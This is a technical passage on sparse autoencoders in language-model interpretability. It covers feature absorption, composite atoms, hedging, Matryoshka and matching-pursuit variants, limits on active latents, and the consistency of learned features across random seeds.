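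*A is for Absorption* finds this pattern in toy experiments that train an SAE with four latents on four planted, perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only in the presence of another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs containing the child, and the child's atom came to include the parent's direction.

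In a variant, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent fired alone and 0.67 when the child fired too. The child's latent had an activation of 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it. The researchers call this partial absorption. All these values fit a child atom tilted about 18° towards the parent. The tilt shrinks with λ, so it can be smaller than in the table.

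Varying the parent's strength also made absorption partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire. These values fit a child's atom tilted about 38° toward the parent's direction. At that tilt, the child's atom supplies a parent strength of about 0.78, and the parent's latent fires only to make up any shortfall.

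A wider dictionary makes the problem worse. With a third latent, the SAE can have atoms for "dog", "labrador" and the composite, so every input needs only one active latent. Adding the composite no longer makes it harder to represent "labrador" without "dog". The composite lowers the penalty by 0.59λ, before shrinkage, on each input with both features, however often they occur apart.

### Composite atoms for features that are not nested

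The same incentive applies to any features that often occur together. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, considered an SAE with three latents and three features: two common ones that often occur together, and a rare one. The SAE might use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for their combination, leaving none for the rare feature. If the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, this gives a lower loss at λ = 0.2 than one latent per feature whenever the rare feature occurs less than about 13% as often as the combination.

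Adding more latents may not recover the rare feature. If the two common features vary in their relative strength, an SAE can use each extra latent to represent another ratio between them. Lowering λ weakens the incentive to combine features, but it also weakens the pressure towards sparse codes. Till doubted that any value of λ would avoid both problems.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using a small network they trained to compress four features into two dimensions. The features formed two pairs, like two shapes and two colours, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored the two shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the two colours likewise along a perpendicular axis. This arrangement is the earlier example of four features in a plane, where atoms turned by 45°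 have the lower penalty if most inputs contain two features.

The SAEs mostly learned those composite atoms. When the two features on an input always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any true features. Anders and colleagues found no learning rate or penalty strength that reliably fixed this. Letting the strengths vary independently produced even cleaner composites, although composites then reduce the L1 norm by less. The reduction is about 6% if the strengths are uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, compared with 29% if they are equal.

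In a further test, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned composites. The penalty alone cannot explain the composites, because with uniform strengths the composite dictionary's L1 norm would be about 23% higher than the true one's. The SAEs that learned them had probably stopped at an imperfect solution.

Till had proposed a penalty on the cosines between atoms, to discourage atoms that share a component. It didn't help in the toy model, because the four composite atoms are exactly as far apart as the four true ones. When the penalty used absolute cosines, some atoms collapsed onto each other. Anders and colleagues expected composites to cause fewer problems with more shapes and colours, because each combination would be much rarer than its parts. That argument doesn't apply to "labrador and dog", which is always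 as common as "labrador" because every labrador is a dog.

### Feature splitting

If every mention of a dog named its breed, and each breed had its own composite atom, the plain dog latent would never fire and the SAE would represent dogs only through breed latents. Researchers call this feature splitting because a latent in a small SAE seems to divide into several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

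Anthropic trained an SAE with 512 latents, one of which responded to the word "the" in mathematical prose. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one latent responded to "the" in texts about complex analysis and another to "the" in texts about topology and abstract algebra. This splitting fits two explanations. Anthropic suggested that the model might have many such fine-grained features, which small SAEs summarise. Till argued instead that the model may have separate features for the word and for the topic, and that larger SAEs have room for more combinations of the two.

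In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues gave evidence that many latents are combinations of simpler parts. When they doubled the size of an SAE, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts the smaller SAE already had, but more sparsely. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and many atoms broke down into simpler parts. In earlier work with this method, an atom for "Einstein" split into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

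Splitting isn't always harmful. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responds to words that start with a capital "L" and another to words that start with a small "l". Someone who wants to detect either case can combine the two latents. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and seems to work.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

The researchers who ran the toy experiments also looked for absorption in real models. They needed a parent concept whose correct label they knew for every token, so they chose a word's first letter. For example, "starts with S" is a parent, and each word beginning with S is a potential child. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained logistic regression probes to read that letter from the model's activation vectors at the new word.

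They then looked for latents that did the same job as the probes in hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Every SAE did worse than the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, as absorption would predict. In SAEs with many active latents, the letter latents caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

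In one SAE on layer 3, a latent for "starts with S" reached an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The word latent's atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the letter latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as the letter latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

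Such a low cosine is compatible with nearly complete absorption. Suppose the part of an activation vector specific to the word "short" has strength 8, and the part for its first letter has strength 1 and is perpendicular to it. The composite's cosine with the letter direction is then 1/√65, or 0.12. Replacing separate word and letter latents with the composite lowers the total L1 norm by 0.94, nearly all of the 1 that the letter latent contributed. The reduction would be only 0.59 if both parts had strength 1.

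The researchers also checked that the model used this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply lowered the model's score for S relative to other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Setting the latent to zero made little difference once they had removed the S direction from its atom. The model had evidently used the part of the atom along the shared S direction to identify the first letter of "short".

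*A is for Absorption* turns this case into a general measure:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects a letter. Add a latent to the group if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. On each of these tokens, find the latent that matters most for the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if that latent's atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.

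The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. This probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several latents. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the prompt.

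Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs, as expected from the dog example. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later applied this method to layer 12 and reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on average. Other latents therefore represented the letter in place of its usual latents on about half of the tokens that the probe classified correctly.

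The toy experiments had already shown absorption without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 perpendicular features. Reconstructing the inputs with the true atoms would have required 2.14 active latents per input on average, but the SAE could use only two. With absorption, 1.9 were enough. A limit slightly above 2.14 would have let either dictionary reconstruct everything, so this test doesn't show that absorption occurs at every limit.

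### A condition that every optimal dictionary must meet

The dog example compares two particular dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a condition that any dictionary must satisfy if it minimises the L1 loss, even locally. The derivation makes no assumptions about how the data arose, but it covers exact, non-negative codes rather than those of a one-step encoder.

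For a given latent i, take every input on which it is silent. On each of these inputs, divide the activation of every other latent j by that latent's average over all inputs. This gives one list of numbers, or point, per input. If aᵢⱼ is the cosine between atoms i and j, the condition is

(1 − aᵢⱼ for every j ≠ i) ∈ convex hull of {(zⱼ/mean(zⱼ) for every j ≠ i) : zᵢ = 0}.

The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. The condition therefore limits the angles between atoms by what the other latents do while latent i is silent. If some inputs activate neither of two latents, the condition for that pair reduces to

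1 − aᵢⱼ ≤ the largest value of zⱼ/mean(zⱼ) on inputs with zᵢ = 0.

A small change to the dictionary shows why an L1 penalty favors absorption. If we add a small amount ε of the dog atom to the labrador atom and lower the dog latent's activation by ε times the labrador latent's, the reconstruction stays the same. Once the labrador atom is rescaled to length 1, the average L1 norm is lower by ε(1 − a) times the labrador latent's average activation, where a is the cosine between the two atoms.

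If "labrador" sometimes occurs without "dog", the change would make the dog latent's activation negative on those inputs. We can prevent this by raising that activation on every input by ε times the largest labrador activation that occurs without "dog", and letting the decoder's constant vector cancel the increase. The total loss then falls only if the change subtracts more than this increase adds, which happens exactly when the pair violates the condition.

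With the true atoms, the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does, so the right-hand side is 0. The atoms are perpendicular, so the left-hand side is 1. The true dictionary therefore fails the condition, as does any dictionary with latents for two perfectly nested concepts, unless their atoms are identical.

After absorption, the two latents never fire together. The left-hand side of the condition is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The composite reaches 50 times its average activation while the dog latent is inactive, and the dog latent reaches 10 times its own average while the composite is inactive, so the condition holds easily in both directions. Splitting also satisfies the condition because latents for different breeds never fire together. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

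The condition for pairs is necessary but not sufficient. If "labrador" occurred without "dog" on a single input in a million, the right-hand side would rise from 0 to 50 and the true atoms would satisfy the condition. Yet the composite dictionary would still have a much lower loss than the true one, because it would reconstruct only that one input badly.

### One atom for every ray

Dorrell also showed that with enough atoms in the dictionary, no input needs more than one active latent. If two latents with different atoms are active on an input, a single new atom pointing in the direction of their combined contribution could replace both. The reconstruction would be the same and the L1 norm smaller, just as the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined.

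Inputs can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray, meaning in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector. The number of rays therefore determines how many atoms the best possible dictionary needs. Inputs very close to the constant vector need no atom.

The dog example has only two rays, "dog" and "dog with labrador", so the composite dictionary is the best at any width. If the strength of "labrador" varied relative to "dog", each ratio would form a new ray, and larger SAEs could keep splitting the concept. Larger dictionaries thus move towards listing common inputs rather than their parts.

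An extra atom can lower the loss used here exactly when some input's residual is longer than λ/2. If the constant vector is left out, the true atoms leave a residual of length 0.71λ on inputs with both features, so an extra atom lowers the loss. The composite dictionary's residuals never exceed λ/2, so an extra atom would not help.

For N inputs, the problem becomes convex once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 atoms, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A million tokens would require about 500 billion atoms. No working SAE is close to this size, and a dictionary that large would still not recover the true features in the dog example.

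### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a published L1 SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of roughly 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs tested when rarer latents were included. A partial search through groups of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

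This result suggests that the SAE is near an optimum of its training objective, not that its latents match true features. In the dog example, the absorbed dictionary passes the test and the true dictionary fails it. The test is also easy to pass, because one token that activates the child without the parent can be enough, and an imperfect encoder can activate the child alone by mistake.

Failures are more informative. Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers and other kinds of text.

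| Activation vectors from | Result |
|---|---|
| Layer 8, OpenWebText | No violating pairs |
| Layer 8, English Wikipedia | No violating pairs |
| Layer 8, French or German Wikipedia, or code | Some violating pairs |
| Layers 7 and 9, OpenWebText | No violating pairs |
| Layer 6, OpenWebText | 22 violating pairs |
| Layer 4, OpenWebText | 146 violating pairs |
| Layer 10, OpenWebText | 3 violating pairs |

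In each violating pair, one latent fired only when the other did, even though their concepts were not nested. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as the title of a French newspaper. On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that latents for ordinary grammar never fired without it. In English text, one of those grammar latents had fired 2,129 times, only 14 of them with the foreign-word latent. Similarly, in Python code, a latent for stray spaces fired whenever a latent for islands and beaches did. Checking the condition can therefore reveal, without labels, that an SAE no longer suits the data it is applied to.

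### Matryoshka SAEs

Both dictionaries in the dog example reconstruct every input perfectly, so we cannot tell from the data alone which is true. If a network stored labradors along the single direction (d + l)/√2, the composite would be the true feature. Any remedy for absorption therefore requires an assumption about how concepts are organised. The experiment with "short" gives some support for assuming separate parent features, since the model seemed to use a direction shared with other words to identify the letter.

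Matryoshka SAEs assume that general concepts are the ones that reconstruct inputs best when only a few latents are available. Their training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups:

loss = sum over group sizes g of ‖x − (reconstruction from the first g latents)‖².

Suppose the first group contains only the dog latent and the second contains both latents. With the true atoms, the first group fails to reconstruct the labrador component on 2% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.02. With absorption, the dog latent is inactive on those inputs, so the first group fails to reconstruct the whole vector and the error rises to 0.04. If each group also has an L1 penalty, absorption lowers the total penalty by about 0.032λ. The true atoms then have the lower loss for any λ below about 0.6.

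In a toy test with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE absorbed parents into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. They also trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but its latent for female words still fired on them.

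On Gemma-2-2B, they used 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048.

| At 40 active latents on average | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected if absorption helps ordinary SAEs reconstruct inputs with a limited number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit on SAEs.

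This protection against absorption depends on a group boundary separating the parent latent from the child. If "dog" and "labrador" both fall within the first 2,048 latents, every group contains both, and the incentive for absorption returns. Drawing the group sizes at random during training would sometimes separate them, but fixed groups scored slightly better on Gemma. A small first group also has too few latents for all the features, which encourages hedging, where the dog atom can lower the error by mixing in some of the labrador direction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

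### Matching pursuit SAEs

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead assume that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while those at the same level, such as two breeds, may have similar directions. They call this conditional orthogonality. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, so siblings with similar directions interfere with one another.

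They address this with the MP-SAE, the matching pursuit encoder from the earlier comparisons. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just selected, so the encoder tends to select a next atom that describes something new. Given the true dog and labrador atoms, it finds both features in two steps.

Costa and colleagues tested this on a synthetic tree of concepts, varying the similarity between siblings. They compared the angles between learned atoms with the true angles, and report that only the MP-SAE, and not the Matryoshka SAE, preserved the structure both within and between levels.

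But matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. If the dictionary contains the composite, its dot product with an input that has both features is 1.41, compared with 1 for each true atom, so matching pursuit selects the composite first, leaving no residual. This also uses one step instead of two, which helps when the number of steps is limited. This may help explain why matching pursuit SAEs recovered features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, where most of the planted features formed trees.

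## Too few latents or the wrong number active: mixtures of correlated features

An SAE can learn the wrong directions even without a sparsity penalty. If it has fewer latents than there are features, or can activate fewer latents than an input has features, minimising reconstruction error favours directions that mix correlated features.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call the corresponding effect in regression omitted-variable bias. Suppose wages depend on both schooling and parents' wealth, but a regression includes only schooling. People with more schooling tend to have wealthier parents, so the coefficient on schooling absorbs part of the effect of wealth. If the true coefficients of two predictors z₁ and z₂ are b and c, leaving out z₂ changes the expected coefficient of z₁ from b to

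b + c·Cov(z₁, z₂)/Var(z₁).

Suppose an SAE with one latent and a decoder bias is trained on two features with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each with strength 1 when active. The first is active on 20% of inputs, the second on 10%, and both on 5%, compared with 2% if they were independent. If the latent fires exactly when the first feature is active, the covariance between the features is 0.03 and the variance of the first is 0.16. The best atom therefore points along d₁ + 0.19d₂, which is tilted about 11° from d₁ towards d₂.

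The tilt grows if the latent's activation can also depend on the second feature. For a linear latent, the best atom is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the direction along which the inputs vary most. The two features have variances of 0.16 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.03, so the best atom is (0.94, 0.35), a tilt of 20°.

| Atom | Inputs on which the latent is active | Mean squared error |
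|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true feature | 20% | 0.090 |
| (0.97, 0.23), best if silent when only the second feature is active | 20% | 0.083 |
| (0.94, 0.35), best linear solution | 25% | 0.079 |

If the features were independent, the covariance would be zero and the best atom would be (1, 0). If they never occurred together, the covariance would be −0.02 and the best atom would be (0.97, −0.26), which subtracts some of the second feature.

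A ReLU cannot improve on the linear solution, because a single latent's reconstructions all lie on one line and the eigenvector already gives the best line. It can match that solution here, since both entries of the eigenvector are positive and no score falls below zero. But a ReLU with a negative offset can also keep the latent at zero when only the second feature is active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The best atom then tilts by 13° instead of 20°, so it still mixes the two features, but less.

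### Toy models with one latent

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". They trained SAEs that had a single ReLU latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs.

| Second feature active when the first is present | When the first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first feature |
| 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
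| 20% | 10% | The same, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

In the second case, where the features are nested, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. The covariance matrix for these frequencies predicts a ratio of 0.25.

With independent features, the decoder's constant vector pointed along the second feature with a length of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. The latent itself was correct. The constant term in any regression absorbs the average effect of omitted variables, though Chanin and colleagues treat the vector as an error.

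A stronger L1 penalty did not help with nested or negatively correlated features, because a nested feature never makes the latent fire on extra inputs and a negative component can only make it fire less. With positive correlation, a strong penalty removed the visible mixing, although the omitted-variable formula still implies a tilt of about 6° at the exact minimum. An SAE with two latents recovered both features whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing. With nested features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

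### Hedging in language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If an atom contains part of a feature that has no latent, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, made a copy of each with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. They then compared each original atom across the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new atoms, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

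On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. The score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but stayed above zero even for the widest SAE. BatchTopK SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty can suppress positive mixing.

A score above zero is weak evidence of hedging by itself. Activation vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. The new atoms, and any changes in the old atoms not caused by hedging, probably both favour the high-variance directions, which would make random directions too lenient a baseline. The score's decline with width is better evidence, because that is what we would expect if hedging were the cause.

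In an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, a single added latent gave a clearer example. It responded to links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Because "rel" is also used in other kinds of links, the old, more general latent had apparently included part of a more specific feature.

*HiPACE* (2026) reports low hedging scores for Pythia-160M, but these do not count against Chanin and colleagues' result, because the score can miss hedging. For each of 50 families of related words, the paper takes the latent that is most often the strongest to fire. The score is 1 minus the absolute cosine between that latent's encoder row and its atom. The reported median score is 0.014, although the reported median cosine of 0.94 would imply 0.06. Hedging adds the second feature to the encoder row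 and the atom in roughly equal measure, so the two can align perfectly even when the latent is badly mixed.

### The narrow groups inside Matryoshka SAEs

The small groups that protect Matryoshka SAEs from absorption are narrow SAEs, so they encourage hedging. In the earlier example, where the first group contains only the dog latent, that group's error is lowest when the dog atom tilts about 11° towards "labrador". The full SAE reconstructs plain dogs less well with a tilted atom, which limits the tilt to about 6° if both groups have equal weight and there is no sparsity penalty. The true atoms give a lower loss than the absorbed ones in this example, but they are not the best solution.

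Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner groups less weight. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption adds a negative one, so a suitable weight can make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents. When the children accompanied the parent on 2%, 20% and 50% of its occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. With a weight of 0.17, the parent latent still mixed in some of the most common child and partly failed to fire for the rarest.

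Chanin and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents in five groups, the smallest having 128. Giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of targeted changes than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE. Higher weights on the smaller groups did better on a closely related test, and they could not explain why.

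### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features. When they lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the true solution, the atoms for the other four features each took on part of the first. The added part was positive for positive correlations and negative for negative ones, and it disappeared when the features were uncorrelated.

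They prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use. Suppose latent i fires on an input where feature j is also active, but the limit on active latents keeps latent j off. Tilting atom i by a small angle θ towards feature j lowers the squared error on that input by about 2θ times the product of the two strengths. On other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to θ², so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall error.

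This proof predicts a positive mixture for any two features that sometimes coincide, even if they are independent or negatively correlated, but the experiments did not find this. The discrepancy is probably because the SAE in the proof has no constant vector. A trained SAE has one, which can supply the average of whatever the code leaves out. Tilting latent i toward feature j then helps only if the code leaves out feature j more often than average when latent i fires, so the sign of the correlation determines the sign of the mixture.

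### Too many active latents

Errors are less systematic when too many latents are active than when too few are. With too many, the SAE can reconstruct its inputs in several ways, as with the rotated dictionaries in earlier sections, and training may settle on a wrong one. In a larger test with 50 correlated features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with 18 active latents learned many features correctly, while one with five had errors in every latent. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar test with 20 features, about five of them active. With six active latents the atoms were slightly wrong, and with eight most were badly wrong.

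The damage from a high limit on active latents depends on the data, since Tang and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered every feature with a limit about three times the true number of active features.

Errors from a low limit are also harder to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered the number of active latents from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the SAE learned the true features. When they raised it from two to 11, many atoms stayed wrong. Another remedy is to train on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one with few active latents and one with many. In the test with 20 features, using four and eight latents and giving the eight-latent error 20 times the weight recovered every feature, although neither number was correct.

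### Choosing λ in regression

Fan and Lv explain that a λ chosen for accurate prediction is often too small to exclude false variables. Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) proved in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* that such a λ can select the wrong variables however much data there is. If only one of d perpendicular predictors matters, the chance of selecting that one and no others is 1/(2d), or 5% for ten predictors.

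When the predictors are perpendicular, the Lasso shrinks every estimate by the same amount. To exclude all the false predictors, that amount must be at least as large as the largest estimate for a false predictor. Shrinking the true predictor's estimate by that much is best for prediction only if noise had raised it by at least as much. Noise raises that estimate half of the time, and its error is the largest of the d errors with probability 1/d.

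In simulations with one relevant predictor out of two, Leng and colleagues found the right model in 16–27% of datasets, and the rate did not improve as the number of observations rose from 40 to 4,000. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) gives an example in which the best λ for prediction selects a wrong set of predictors with probability approaching 1 as the numbers of observations and predictors grow, although a larger λ can select the right set. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) reaches a similar negative conclusion about cross-validation, the standard way to estimate prediction error.

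Reconstruction error is an even worse guide to the number of active latents in an SAE than prediction error is to λ in regression. Prediction error on new observations rises again when λ is too small. But an SAE computes each code from the same vector it reconstructs, so the lowest achievable error can only fall as more latents are allowed to fire. Researchers therefore need another way to decide when to stop adding active latents, and a preference for short, readable codes can lead them to stop too early. A badly chosen λ harms only the code when the dictionary is known, but an SAE learns its atoms under the limit on active latents, so the wrong limit also changes the atoms' directions.

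### A diagnostic based on the atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active latents that minimizes the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms. If several atoms contain part of the same feature, they become more similar, and the average rises. In the test with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true number, 11. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that minimum, the shortage of latents still caused hedging.

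The diagnostic assumes that the true directions are perpendicular or overlap only by chance. If a model represents related concepts with similar directions, the true dictionary might not have the lowest average.

In language models, the minimum was clear for Llama-3.2-1B but broad for Gemma-2-2B. For both, the average cosine rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes that used a few latents to predict labelled concepts did best near the same number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the diagnostic mainly to rule out numbers that are clearly too low. They estimate that 200–250 active latents is right for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while most of the published SAEs they surveyed, across several models, have fewer than 100. They suspect, but did not test, that having too few active latents partly explains disappointing results from steering, since adding a mixed atom to a model's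 activations changes several concepts at once.

Probe accuracy is only indirect support, because Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines also did well on a similar measure. There may also be no single correct number of active latents. With 750 active latents on Gemma, some atoms seemed cleaner than with 200, and others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this to mean that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others.

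Having the estimated 200 latents active would also create a problem for sparse recovery. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and these SAEs have 32,768 latents. By Wainwright's threshold, if the atoms were random and known, the Lasso would need about 4,360 dimensions to select 200 active atoms reliably. With 2,304 dimensions, it could reliably select about 105. Keeping the number of active latents low enough for reliable selection could therefore cause hedging.

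### Comparing SAEs at equal sparsity

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and prefer the type with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice by building an SAE from the 50 true features and comparing it with trained ones. With five active latents, the SAE built from the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE had 2.73. The trained SAE had lower error at every setting below 11 active latents. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes the extreme case of one active latent, where the trained SAE reconstructed better even though its learned features bore almost no relation to the true ones.

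The comparison slightly favours the trained SAE, because the SAE built from the true features has no constant vector. By a rough calculation, adding the best constant vector would lower that SAE's error from 4.88 to about 4.3, so most of the difference in error must come from the mixed atoms.

This weakens the case for Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs where that case is based on better reconstruction at equal sparsity. If the limit on active latents is below the true number of active features, a type of SAE can reconstruct better by mixing features more effectively. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made all the features in their 2026 benchmark rarer and lowered the number of active latents to match, matching pursuit SAEs still reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs still recovered features best.

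## Same data, different random seeds

To check an SAE without knowing the true features, researchers can retrain it on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. If the two runs produce different dictionaries, at most one of them can be the complete true dictionary.

Two runs that learn different latents could still both be partly right. If the model has more features than the SAE has latents, the runs can find different subsets of the true features. But suppose the true dictionary is the same size as the SAE's, and the runs share a fraction s of their latents. Any feature that both runs learned correctly is among the shared latents, and together the runs can't find more features than the dictionary contains. The fractions of correct latents in the two runs therefore add up to at most 1 + s, and their average is at most (1 + s)/2.

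### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired latents one to one between the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine, once with the atoms and once with the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

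Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. If the true dictionaries were the same size as the SAEs, at most 71% of the latents across the two runs could be correct in the first case, and 65% in the second.

Some of the unshared latents seem meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched to in the other run was about 0.1. With nine runs instead of two, the share of latents that appeared in only one run fell to about 35%. This fits the idea that each run finds a different part of a larger set of features, but random baselines have shown that a latent can be easy to explain without being a true feature.

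Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in a position paper on the consistency of SAE features. They reported an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between the paired atoms of TopK SAEs trained on language model activations. This doesn't contradict the lower figures, which are shares of matches rather than average similarities. If half of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, which can exclude latents whose atoms agree.

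In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2 and compared only their atoms. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any atom in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own atom. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (at most 5%).

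The pairing method explains little of the difference between 42% and 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing, and Paulo and Belrose also found that one-to-one pairing made almost no difference. The studies also used different language models and SAE sizes and treated encoder rows differently, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared fewer latents when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and more when the SAEs were trained for longer.

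The choice of threshold matters too. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random atoms in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But it still allows an angle of 45°. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, the true labrador atom and the composite atom have a cosine of 0.71, so if one run learned the true atom and the other learned the composite, they would count as a match. With a threshold of 0.9, Chen and colleagues found matches for fewer than 1% of latents in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

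### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

L1 SAEs were the most consistent, and Paulo and Belrose found the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, so the order may depend on training and tuning. L1 SAEs may agree more partly because the L1 penalty differs between dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well, which leaves fewer equally good solutions. But the dictionary with the lowest penalty can be wrong, for example because it has composite atoms.

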